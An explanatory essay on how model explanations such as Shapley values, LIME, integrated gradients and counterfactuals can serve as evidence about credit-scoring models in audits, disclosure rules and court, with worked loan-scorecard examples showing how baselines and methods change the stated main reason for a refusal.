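# Model explanations as evidence in audits, regulation and court

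## What a model explanation is and what it could prove

A model explanation is an account of why a computer model produced a particular output. For example, a bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant that the main reason was her debt ratio, the share of her income that already goes to repaying debts. For complex models, software computes these explanations. Lenders give them to customers, auditors and regulators read them when they check a model, and parties to lawsuits offer them to judges. All of these people treat the explanations as evidence, so it matters what they can prove.

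Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and the explanation cites her debt ratio. This could be a claim about the model, that it computed a low score largely because of the number in the debt-ratio field. It could be a claim about causes in the world, that high debt causes people to default or that her debts caused the refusal. Or it could be a claim about the organisation's reasons, that the bank turned her down for a reason the law accepts. Each claim needs its own proof, and explanation software bears directly only on the claim about the model.

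### Models, scores and explanations

A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes it as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a single number. Each input is called a feature, such as income or length of credit history. In lending, the output is usually a score, which the bank compares with a cut-off. The bank's decision can also depend on things other than the score. If it refuses someone with a passing score because a document is missing, an explanation of the score won't show why.

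Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 700 points, takes off 5 for each percentage point of debt ratio, adds 4 for each year of credit history, and refuses anyone below 560. An applicant with a debt ratio of 45% and six years of history gets 700 − 225 + 24 = 499 and is refused. The average applicant, with a ratio of 30% and eleven years of history, gets 594. The debt ratio accounts for 5 × (45 − 30) = 75 points of the 95-point gap and the shorter history for 4 × (11 − 6) = 20, so the debt ratio was the main reason. This breakdown is a feature attribution, and the average applicant is its baseline. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula, weight times distance from the average, for models that add up weighted features.

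The choice of baseline can change the main reason given for a refusal, even when the model, the applicant's data and the decision stay the same. Suppose the bank's mortgage customers average a debt ratio of 40% and 25 years of history. Compared with them, the same applicant loses 25 points to debt and 76 to her short history, so her short history becomes the main reason.

Anyone can work through that scorecard by hand, which makes it an interpretable model, one whose own calculation is the explanation. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, class small decision trees and regression models as interpretable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that "interpretable" here usually means readable by someone with training, and that banks often choose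 simple models because their own staff can work with them.

Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so people rely on post-hoc explanations instead. Separate software computes these after the fact, often by feeding the model chosen inputs and recording its outputs. Common kinds are Shapley values and LIME, which both give each feature a share of the output, and counterfactuals, which state what change would have reversed the decision.

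The refusal letter explains one decision, while other explanations cover a whole model, and the two can differ. In Górski's example, income might account for half of the total importance across all applicants, while credit history decides a particular case. A bank that sends an applicant a chart of each factor's average importance therefore hasn't told her why it refused her. An explanation of her refusal also doesn't show how the model treats applicants over 50 as a group.

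### Why proof about the model stops at the model

A model might predict default partly from the number of calls a borrower has had from debt collectors. If it relies heavily on that number, an accurate explanation will rank it first. But collectors call because people have stopped paying, so blocking the calls would not prevent defaults. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, reproduced this pattern in small simulated systems whose causes they knew. SHAP, the common software for Shapley values, gave a high share to a feature that was itself a result of the outcome, although changing the feature did not change the outcome. They also found that a real cause got a low share when its whole effect ran through another feature the model used. Losing a job, for example, might get a low share in a model that already counts missed payments. A feature's share alone therefore cannot establish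 whether the feature causes the outcome.

Switching a feature on and off inside the model and watching the output does not by itself show causation. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) calls the result a "model intervention effect" and treats it as an association the model learned from data. The paper sets out conditions that justify a causal reading and warns of the risk from unrecorded variables. Sarpong and Commey list statements from published applied papers, such as "Feature i caused the prediction", and find that no standard attribution method supports them without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

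The right calculation also depends on the claim someone wants to prove. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version credits only features that the model uses, while the observational version also credits features that merely correlate with those. In a model of five-year mortality, fitted to survey data on 25,535 people, the observational version gave body mass index a share of the credit even though the model did not include it. On loan data, the researchers moved each applicant's features to the average in order of their shares, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. A bank explaining a refusal therefore has good reason to use the interventional version. On gene data, where the researchers had picked 40 of 1,000 genes to drive a simulated drug response, the observational ranking recovered more of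 the 40. It did so by spreading credit over correlated genes, which helps a biologist decide what to test next but does not prove causation.

An explanation can describe a model's calculation accurately without giving a lawful reason for the decision. In one of Górski's sample explanations, being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. That could be an accurate account of the model, and it would be evidence against the bank. A debt ratio seems less suspect, but Górski also notes that neutral-looking data can stand in for race or gender, and an attribution measures how much a field contributed without showing what the field stands in for.

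Lawyers often call the missing piece a justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which identifies the factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which also says why the decision was right. Górski wants banks to give a justification that sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument connecting them. He argues that much explanation software offers the equivalent of a record of a judge's firing neurons, which nobody asks a judge to provide. The comparison works well where a reviewer can assess the stated reasons on their own merits, but less well when an applicant alleges discrimination. The dispute may then be about what actually caused the decision, which a well-drafted justification could hide, so the applicant also needs an accurate account of the model.

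### Proving and disclosing

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is thin. LibreTexts' *The Burden of Proof*, an open textbook, divides it into a burden of producing evidence and a burden of persuading the judge or jury. Most US civil cases require persuasion by a preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, defines this as "more probably true than not true". Criminal prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, which is a much stricter standard.

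The preponderance standard requires only that the particular claim at issue be more likely true than not. If a jury has to decide whether age drove the refusal of an application, a printout that lists age first helps only to the extent that someone knows how often the software is right in similar cases. If the software names the correct feature four times in ten, the printout alone would not meet the standard.

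Admissibility is the judge's yes-or-no ruling on whether the jury may consider an item of evidence, and weight is how much the item counts once admitted. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the party offering expert testimony must show that the expert's methods are probably reliable. The committee notes describe this as a lower bar than showing that the expert is correct. An explanation can therefore be admissible even if it is wrong, and cross-examination is supposed to expose the error.

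A duty to disclose is something else again. It obliges an organisation to hand over certain information whether or not anyone disputes the decision, whereas a duty to prove arises in a dispute and falls on whoever has the burden. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, sorted European disclosure rules for private decisions by how much they demand:

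- Online marketplaces must give the main parameters behind a ranking and their relative importance.
- A Belgian insurance law requires all the criteria an insurer uses to sort customers.
- Guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, asks for the rationale behind a decision, which Bibal and colleagues read as how the features combined.
- Financial regulators can demand information about an entire algorithmic trading system.

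Public authorities must state the factual and legal grounds of a decision, but learning algorithms do not work with legal grounds. A marketplace has a lighter duty. It can list a few parameters without proving anything about whether its ranking was fair.

### Who explains, and to whom

| Setting | Who produces the explanation | Who receives it | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The organisation's own staff, or an auditor with access to the model | The auditor, then whoever relies on the audit report | Staff fix the wrong thing, or a fault stays in use with an auditor's approval |
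| Regulatory disclosure | The organisation that made the decision | The person affected, or a regulator | The person corrects the wrong problem or misses an error, and the organisation may have broken its duty |
| Lawsuit | Usually an expert for one side | The judge, the jury and the opposing side | The judge excludes it or the jury discounts it; if nobody notices, the wrong side may win |

The auditor has the best chance of catching a mistake and may not need the explanation at all. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain the system. An auditor with access to the model can run thousands of test cases through it and compare the results with what the explanation implies.

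An applicant refused by a bank usually has only the letter giving its reasons, and the bank chose what to put in it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant in this position, who cannot verify how the bank assessed her data, test the effect of a change or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart also reviewed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 when they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 when they had none.

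The gap is striking, but it is weak evidence of causation. Stewart coded the cases alone and writes that the association "almost certainly reflects selection effects", meaning that the cases with access may have differed from the rest in other ways. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having access if they could state a specific, testable claim, which people with strong cases are more likely to manage.

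The kind of explanation that is useful also depends on the area of law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) finds that company directors who rely on a model's recommendation, and people affected by a decision, need an explanation of that particular decision, whereas product safety and liability law concerns the model as a whole.

### Checking the model and checking the explanation

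Validating a model means testing its outputs against what it was supposed to get right. In *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2021), Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, a federal judge and two computer scientists, propose that courts ask about validity, meaning how accurately a system does what its designers built it to do, and reliability, meaning how consistently it does so in similar circumstances. A bank can run its model on past loans that weren't used to build it and count how often the forecast matched what the borrower did. This test is incomplete because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

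Validating an explanation means testing whether the stated reasons match the model's calculation. Phillips and colleagues distinguish "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy", and a system can have either without the other. A model may forecast defaults very well while the software that explains its forecasts names the wrong feature. If a bad model rejects applicants because of a corrupted postcode field, an explanation that names the postcode is accurate, and it is valuable to the applicants because the model is at fault.

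An explanation can be checked by changing the feature it names and running the model again. On the scorecard above, cutting the applicant's debt ratio from 45% to 30% should raise her score by exactly 75 points. Explanations of complex models are harder to check, because the features interact and nobody has a list of the true reasons for the output to compare the explanation with. Fresz and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on the best way to evaluate explanations, and that different tests can give contradictory results.

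Different people are also responsible for the two kinds of checking. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), developers and the authorities that use a model must show that it is reliable, while the person affected must find the error in the decision about her. She depends on the explanation to find it. If she complains and the bank replies with its model's record on past loans, the reply may be true, but it is not evidence that her debt ratio was the main reason for the decision.

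## How explanations are calculated and why methods disagree

When a bank tells an applicant that it refused her mainly because of her debt ratio, it relies on a calculation whose settings she does not see. Each feature's share of the score was easy to work out on the earlier scorecard, which only adds up points. In most models complex enough to need explanation software, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, so the software also has to divide their joint effects between them.

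Suppose a bank uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 600:

Score = 700 − 60A − 30B − 50AB

A is 1 if the applicant has a high debt ratio, B is 1 if she has a short credit history, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term subtracts another 50 points if she has both. An applicant with both scores 700 − 60 − 30 − 50 = 560, and the bank refuses her. She would have scored 640 with only the high debt ratio and 670 with only the short history, so the bank would not have refused her for either fault alone.

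### Shapley values

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a shared cost among players. A model explanation treats the features as players and divides among them the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline's. Starting from the baseline, the software changes one feature at a time to the applicant's value and records how much the score moves. It then averages each feature's effect over every possible order of changes.

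If the baseline is a faultless applicant, who scores 700, there are two orders:

| Order | Change from debt ratio | Change from short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 700 to 640: −60 | 640 to 560: −80 |
| Short history first | 670 to 560: −110 | 700 to 670: −30 |
| Average | −85 | −55 |

The shares add up to the whole gap of 140 points, and each feature has absorbed half of the 50-point joint penalty. For n features, the general formula for feature i is:

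φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the calculation uses the applicant's values only for the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before i. Two features give four sets, but twenty give more than a million. Software therefore usually works from a sample, so repeated runs can give slightly different results.

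*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and proved that only one way of dividing the gap has three attractive properties. The shares add up to the gap, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This theorem is a good reason to use Shapley values once v is chosen, but it doesn't determine which v to choose. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that researchers had defined v in several ways that give very different shares.

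### A change of baseline

The bank could compare the applicant with its usual customers instead of a faultless one. Suppose 80% of those customers have a high debt ratio, 10% have a short history, and the two are unrelated. Their average score is 645. The expected score is 632 for someone known only to have a high debt ratio, 582 for someone known only to have a short history, and 560, as before, for someone with both. The debt ratio therefore lowers the score by 13 points if it is considered first and by 22 if it is considered second, so its share is the average, −17.5. The short history lowers the score by 63 points if considered first and by 72 if considered second, so its share is −67.5.

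The main reason has changed from debt to credit history, as it did on the earlier scorecard, and both calculations are correct. High debt is so common among this bank's customers that it explains little of why she scored below them, but it explains much of why she fell short of a perfect record. Testimony that debt was "the main reason" is therefore incomplete unless the expert also names the baseline. US credit rules accept more than one.

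Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give a similar example with two population groups in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. When they compared a person with her own group, one feature got nearly all the credit, and when they compared her with everyone, the other feature did. They argue that a lender whose interests conflict with the applicant's can pick whichever reference group suits it, and that an outsider has no objective ground for calling the choice wrong. This is a strong objection to letting the lender choose after a dispute has begun, but it has less force if a regulator or court sets the reference group beforehand.

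### A postcode that the model never reads

The bank now adds a third field to its data, a flag C for applicants from certain postcodes. The formula does not use C, but in this population everyone from those postcodes has a short credit history and nobody else does, so C always equals B.

When Shapley software treats a feature as unknown, it still has to give the model some value for it. It can draw values independently, from the whole population regardless of the applicant's known features, or conditionally, from only the people who share her known values. Chen and colleagues' interventional and observational versions differ in the same way.

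With independent filling-in, the postcode (C) gets 0 because changing it never changes the score, and the other shares stay at −17.5 and −67.5. With conditional filling-in, the short history (B) can be inferred from the postcode. Learning either one lowers the expected score from 645 to 582, and learning the other afterwards doesn't change it further. B and C therefore get −33 each, and the debt ratio gets −19.

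Suppose most people in those postcodes belong to one ethnic group, and the applicant alleges discrimination. If she claims that the model used her postcode, the zero is the right evidence and the −33 would mislead the court. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of this mistake. On a diabetes dataset, they fitted a linear model that used only three of the ten available features, and the conditional method still attributed part of the prediction to each of the other seven.

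She might claim instead that the scorecard disadvantages people from her area, whichever fields it uses. This would be a claim of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The bank could not then rely on the zero as a defence, because the short-history field carries the same information as the postcode. Everyone in those postcodes has a short history, so the bank refuses the 80% who also have high debt and approves the other 20%. Everyone elsewhere scores at least 640, and the bank approves them all. The −33 suggests a disadvantage, but these approval rates measure it directly and are much better evidence than either Shapley value.

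If she claims that the bank chose credit history because it stands in for ethnicity, she needs evidence about how and why the bank built the scorecard, which neither number provides.

Conditional shares also depend on how many overlapping fields the data contains, which is another weakness in a dispute. If the bank added two more unused fields that always match B, the four matching fields would get −16.2 each and the debt ratio would get −20.2. Debt would become the main reason even though the model had not changed.

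There is still a serious case for the conditional method. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software that computes conditional Shapley values, notes that independent filling-in runs the model on implausible combinations of features, where its output has little practical meaning. In the example, independent filling-in would create applicants who have short histories but live outside the flagged postcodes. This is harmless here because the model ignores C. If a model read both fields, the applicant's explanation would include scores for such people, which could be arbitrary. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that independent and single-baseline methods overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the patterns in the data, though the algebra is what matters for a claim about what the model reads.

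The conditional method is also harder to carry out. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that analysts usually don't know how the features depend on each other and have to estimate it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out a problem with using the raw data instead. If each of an applicant's values is unique, such as an income recorded to the penny, any one of them identifies her, so all her features get equal shares. Analysts can avoid this by grouping similar values, but the shares then depend on the width of the groups.

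The name "SHAP" covers more than one method, so it doesn't show which one someone used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, then proposed approximations that assume the features are independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and income, debt and postcode rarely are.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to approximate a complex model near one case. The software takes the model and the applicant's data, creates many altered copies of her and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble her most. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises:

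Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, z is an altered copy of the applicant's data, and π(z) is the copy's weight, which shrinks with its distance from the applicant. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The output is the coefficients in g.

The loan example has only four possible versions of the applicant. If the software tries each equally often and gives her actual record a weight of 1, each version with one fault removed a weight of 1/4, and the faultless version a weight of 1/16, the best-fitting formula is 732 − 100A − 70B. If all four versions have equal weight, it is 712.5 − 85A − 55B.

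The coefficients of −100 and −70 estimate how much the score would move if someone changed a feature near the applicant's actual position. They are not shares of a gap, so they add up to −170 rather than −140. Removing only her high debt would raise her score by 110 points, and removing only her short history would raise it by 80. LIME's estimates get closer to those figures as the software gives more weight to close copies.

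Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weights as a heuristic choice and found a set of weights that makes this kind of fit return Shapley values exactly. Their method, KernelSHAP, forces the simple formula to match the model at both the baseline and the applicant, which gives −85 and −55 here. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a straight-line formula may fit badly if the model bends sharply near the applicant, and suggest reporting how well it fits.

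### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes as one input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients for neural networks, where software can compute these rates quickly. The method starts at a baseline and moves all the features towards the applicant's values together, in a straight line. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

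IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model, x is the applicant, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. To apply this to the loan, we let A and B take any value between 0 and 1. With the faultless applicant as the baseline, the gradient for debt goes steadily from −60 to −110 as α increases, and averages −85. The gradient for short history goes from −30 to −80 and averages −55.

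These are the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods don't agree for every formula. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers. A lender might, for instance, score applicants by the lower of two credit ratings. If an applicant has ratings of 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients attributes her whole score to the lower rating, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. The lower rating limits her score, but the score would be zero if the other rating were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

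The original case for integrated gradients included an argument from mathematical properties that the method was the natural one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves four replacement uniqueness results, each from a different set of properties. An expert who calls the method "the unique solution" should therefore state which properties the claim assumes. The method needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out the tree-based models that are common in credit scoring.

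### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. Given the model, the applicant's data x and a distance measure d, it finds the altered data x′ that minimises d(x, x′) while scoring at least 600. Its output is a statement such as "you would have received the loan with a lower debt ratio".

For this applicant, the search finds two changes that would each be enough for approval. Correcting the debt ratio gives a score of 670, and correcting the short credit history gives 640. The two changes are equally close if distance is the number of features changed. But if distance is the time the applicant would need, paying off debt may be closer, because she can do little to speed up a credit history.

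In the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 real loan applicants with 20 features each, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant they examined under a common type of model. The lender can choose which to send, so it could send an applicant one that is true but unhelpful and leave out one she could act on. Each counterfactual is still a definite claim that anyone with access to the model can check by running it once, unlike a statement that debt contributed 85 points.

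### How often methods disagree in practice

The same refusal has now produced these explanations:

| Calculation | High debt ratio | Short history | Postcode flag | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, faultless baseline | −85 | −55 | 0 | Debt |
| Shapley, population, independent | −17.5 | −67.5 | 0 | History |
| Shapley, population, conditional | −19 | −33 | −33 | History and postcode tie |
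| LIME, weights as above | −100 | −70 | not included | Debt |
| Integrated gradients, faultless baseline | −85 | −55 | 0 | Debt |
| Counterfactual search | change wins approval | change wins approval | change has no effect | None |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the issue in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all said the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. The data scientists worried when methods named different top features, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

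The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network fitted to this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing feature rankings for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German Credit data, perhaps because it has more features to rank, but LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images. Part of the disagreement arose because some of the methods were plain gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly, rather than the feature's share of the prediction. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do when methods disagreed.

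Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found that explanation methods still disagree in credit scoring. They trained a model on 32,581 loan applications to predict defaults, then ranked its features by average importance. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. Owning a home ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. A bank that lists three reasons in a letter depends on which features rank in the top three, so agreement on the top ten would not help it much. The study used one dataset and averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, so it does not show how often the two methods would give an individual applicant different main reasons.

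*XALIGN* (2026) found more agreement on the German Credit data, where two versions of SHAP and LIME gave similar patterns for loan duration, loan amount and checking-account status. The paper describes agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as likely where features interact or data is thin. But methods can agree because they share an assumption, so their agreement isn't necessarily independent confirmation. In the loan example, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all rank debt first when the baseline is a faultless record. Averaging integrated gradients over the bank's customers instead gives −17.5 and −67.5, the same values as the Shapley calculation.

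An expert also cannot settle a disagreement by pointing to a generally superior method, because *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found in controlled tests that no attribution method did best under all conditions. It is more useful to find the source of the difference, some of which may be random. To measure the random part, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) runs each method repeatedly on the same cases and records how much the attribution shares vary, which gives a noise level for judging other changes. It compares SHAP with LIME only after converting their outputs to ranks or proportions, because the raw numbers are in different units.

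Sarpong and Commey trace much of the remaining disagreement to the analyst's choices, including the baseline, the treatment of absent features and the size of the neighbourhood around the case. If two experts make the same choices and their results still differ by more than noise would explain, one of them may have made an error. Both calculations may be right if the experts made different choices, and the court then has to decide which comparison fits the claim.

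### Equally accurate models can give different reasons

Two models can make the same decisions and still have different explanations. Suppose the bank had instead adopted the formula 700 − 30A − 60B − 50AB, which swaps the penalties for the two faults. Someone with only high debt now scores 670, someone with only a short history scores 640, and someone with both still scores 560. This scorecard approves and refuses the same people as the original, so its decisions are equally accurate. But for someone with both faults, compared with an applicant with neither, the Shapley values are now −55 for debt and −85 for short history. The bank could therefore change the main reason in these applicants' refusal letters from high debt to short history without changing any decisions.

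Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations. The study trained four types of tree-based model and a logistic regression, a simpler weighted-sum model, on 24 datasets. For cases where all five models made the same prediction, it compared their SHAP rankings in pairs. The rankings differed substantially (a correlation below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match) in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. In 76.8%, the models differed on at least one of the top three features. Tree-based models agreed with each other more than they did with the logistic regression.

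Those percentages probably overstate the effect of the model alone. The models differed slightly in accuracy, averaging from 79% for the logistic regression to 83% for the best tree-based model. The study also used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the logistic regression, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that the tree version makes its own assumption about how features are distributed. Still, many pairs of tree-based models also disagreed, even though they all used the same version. Bordt and colleagues saw a similar effect with counterfactuals. For a typical German Credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under a tree-based model also worked under logistic regression.

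Sometimes the reasons differ because one feature already reflects another. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a record of past default was among the strongest factors in a logistic regression but ranked sixteenth of seventeen in their more accurate, complex model. That model relied on the lender's internal loan grade, which already reflected past defaults. A letter based on it could omit a borrower's defaults and still describe the calculation accurately, but mislead her about why she was refused.

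An explanation of the bank's model can still be true even if another model would have given different reasons. Those reasons are irrelevant if the dispute is about what the bank's model did. They matter when the bank presents the explanation as a fact about the applicant, for instance that debt makes her a poor risk. An equally accurate model that attributes the risk to her credit history is then evidence against that claim. However, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different attributions do not conclusively prove that two models work differently inside.

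Models that make the same predictions can rely on different features, which limits what a challenger can prove with a substitute model. An expert without access to the bank's model might train a similar one on public data and explain that. In Thackshanaramana's test on census income data, sex was consistently among the main features of the logistic regression, while a tree-based model that made the same predictions relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation. If the bank used the tree-based model, an expert who explained the logistic regression would report sex as a leading factor, but that finding would describe a model the bank hadn't used to assess the applicant.

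## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

An expert can explain the right model and still get the explanation wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and adds that studies of these measures have found many of them unreliable. Tests that contradict each other usually do so because they check different claims.

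### Resetting a feature

The simplest test is to change a feature that the explanation names and run the model again:

Δᵢ = f(x with feature i reset) − f(x)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant, and a reset replaces one of her values with the baseline's. The loan scorecard is 700 − 60A − 30B − 50AB, where A is 1 for high debt, B is 1 for a short history, and each is 0 otherwise. The applicant had both and scored 560. Measured against a baseline with neither, her Shapley values were 85 points lost for debt and 55 for history.

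Resetting A raises her score by 110 points, to 670, and resetting B raises it by 80, to 640. Debt comes first in both the explanation and the test, so the explanation ranks the problems correctly. But it underestimates by 25 points how much she would gain from fixing either one alone.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two common versions of the test. Comprehensiveness resets the named features and measures how much the output changes. Sufficiency keeps the named features and resets everything else. A letter that names only debt does well on comprehensiveness, because the bank would have approved the applicant if her debt had been reset. It does badly on sufficiency, because an applicant with only the debt problem scores 640 and gets the loan, so her debt alone was not enough for a refusal.

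Resetting one feature at a time can miss a feature that matters. Suppose a lender takes off 50 points if an applicant has a missed payment, a court judgment or both. As Shanklin and colleagues note of penalties like this, resetting only one doesn't change the score of someone who has both, so neither appears to matter. Resetting both together reveals the penalty.

A more serious objection is that resets, like independent filling-in, can create applicants who could not exist. If a complex model gives such an applicant an arbitrary score, the tester cannot tell how much of the change in score came from the reset feature and how much from the unrealistic combination of features.

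One response, called ROAR, is to delete the feature from the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. But this tests the new model, not the original, and *AGOP-IxG* points out that it measures a feature's importance overall, not the quality of one person's explanation. In a dispute about one applicant, it is probably better to reset her values to ones that similar real applicants have, and to report how many such applicants there are. The objection has little force when the dispute is about the altered record itself. If she says the bank recorded her debt ratio wrongly, the corrected record describes a real person, and the tester should run the model on it.

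### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the reset test into a single number:

Infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

I is the change to the inputs and φ is the list of attributions, so I·φ is the change in output that the explanation predicts. The term in square brackets is the actual change in output. E is the average over the resets the tester chooses, and a perfect score is zero.

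For the two single resets, each gap is 25 points and the infidelity is (625 + 625) / 2 = 625. No method whose shares add up to 140 could score lower, because the two gains add up to 190, with each reset removing the whole 50-point joint penalty. The table compares the Shapley values with the LIME coefficients from the earlier example and with the single-reset gains.

| Explanation (debt, history) | Error, debt reset | Error, history reset | Error, both reset | Infidelity, single resets | Infidelity, all three |
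|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (85, 55) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 625 | 417 |
| LIME (100, 70) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 367 |
| Single-reset gains (110, 80) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 833 |

The single-reset gains have the lowest infidelity if the tester changes one feature at a time, although they add up to 190 points for fixing both problems and the applicant would get only 140. LIME has the lowest infidelity if all three resets count equally, and the Shapley values do if only the joint reset counts. Yeh and colleagues showed that no explanation can do better than Shapley values under one weighting of the resets. An expert who favours Shapley values can therefore choose a test on which they are certain to score best, so an infidelity figure means little without the list of resets and a reason for choosing them.

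Shanklin and colleagues proved that any one of three tests, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two. They rewrote eight published tests in a common form and concluded that the tests differ mostly in what each assumes an explanation means. In their credit example, a short history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 points equally between short history and heavy credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons would list late payments and enquiries instead.

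That letter gets the top mark on a test that rewards naming factors that account for large shares of the gap. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower her risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Single resets fail on either-or penalties, so Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that they are always the right test. I can't refute their main point, that the tester has to decide which claim to test before choosing the test.

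An explanation method's score also needs to be compared with that of a simpler method. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on the internal features of a language model by switching features off in 100 sentences. SHAP values computed for each sentence seemed much better than averaged values at finding the features that mattered. This advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence, although the sentence-level values still predicted the direction of the effects better. A comparable check in lending would test whether SHAP finds influential features better than a list of the applicant's most unusual values does.

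### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, explanations that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's answer, depend on the model at all. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the new map with the old one. In a second test, they retrained the network on shuffled labels. A map that barely changes cannot be showing what the network learned. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed.

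Later work only partly supported these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the network's gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights, but that results depended on how the tester randomised them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that results also depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label. Its 2018 failures therefore don't prove that it is insensitive to the model in every task. Researchers still treat it with suspicion, and *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026), a benchmark of 15 image explainers, lists it as a sanity-check control.

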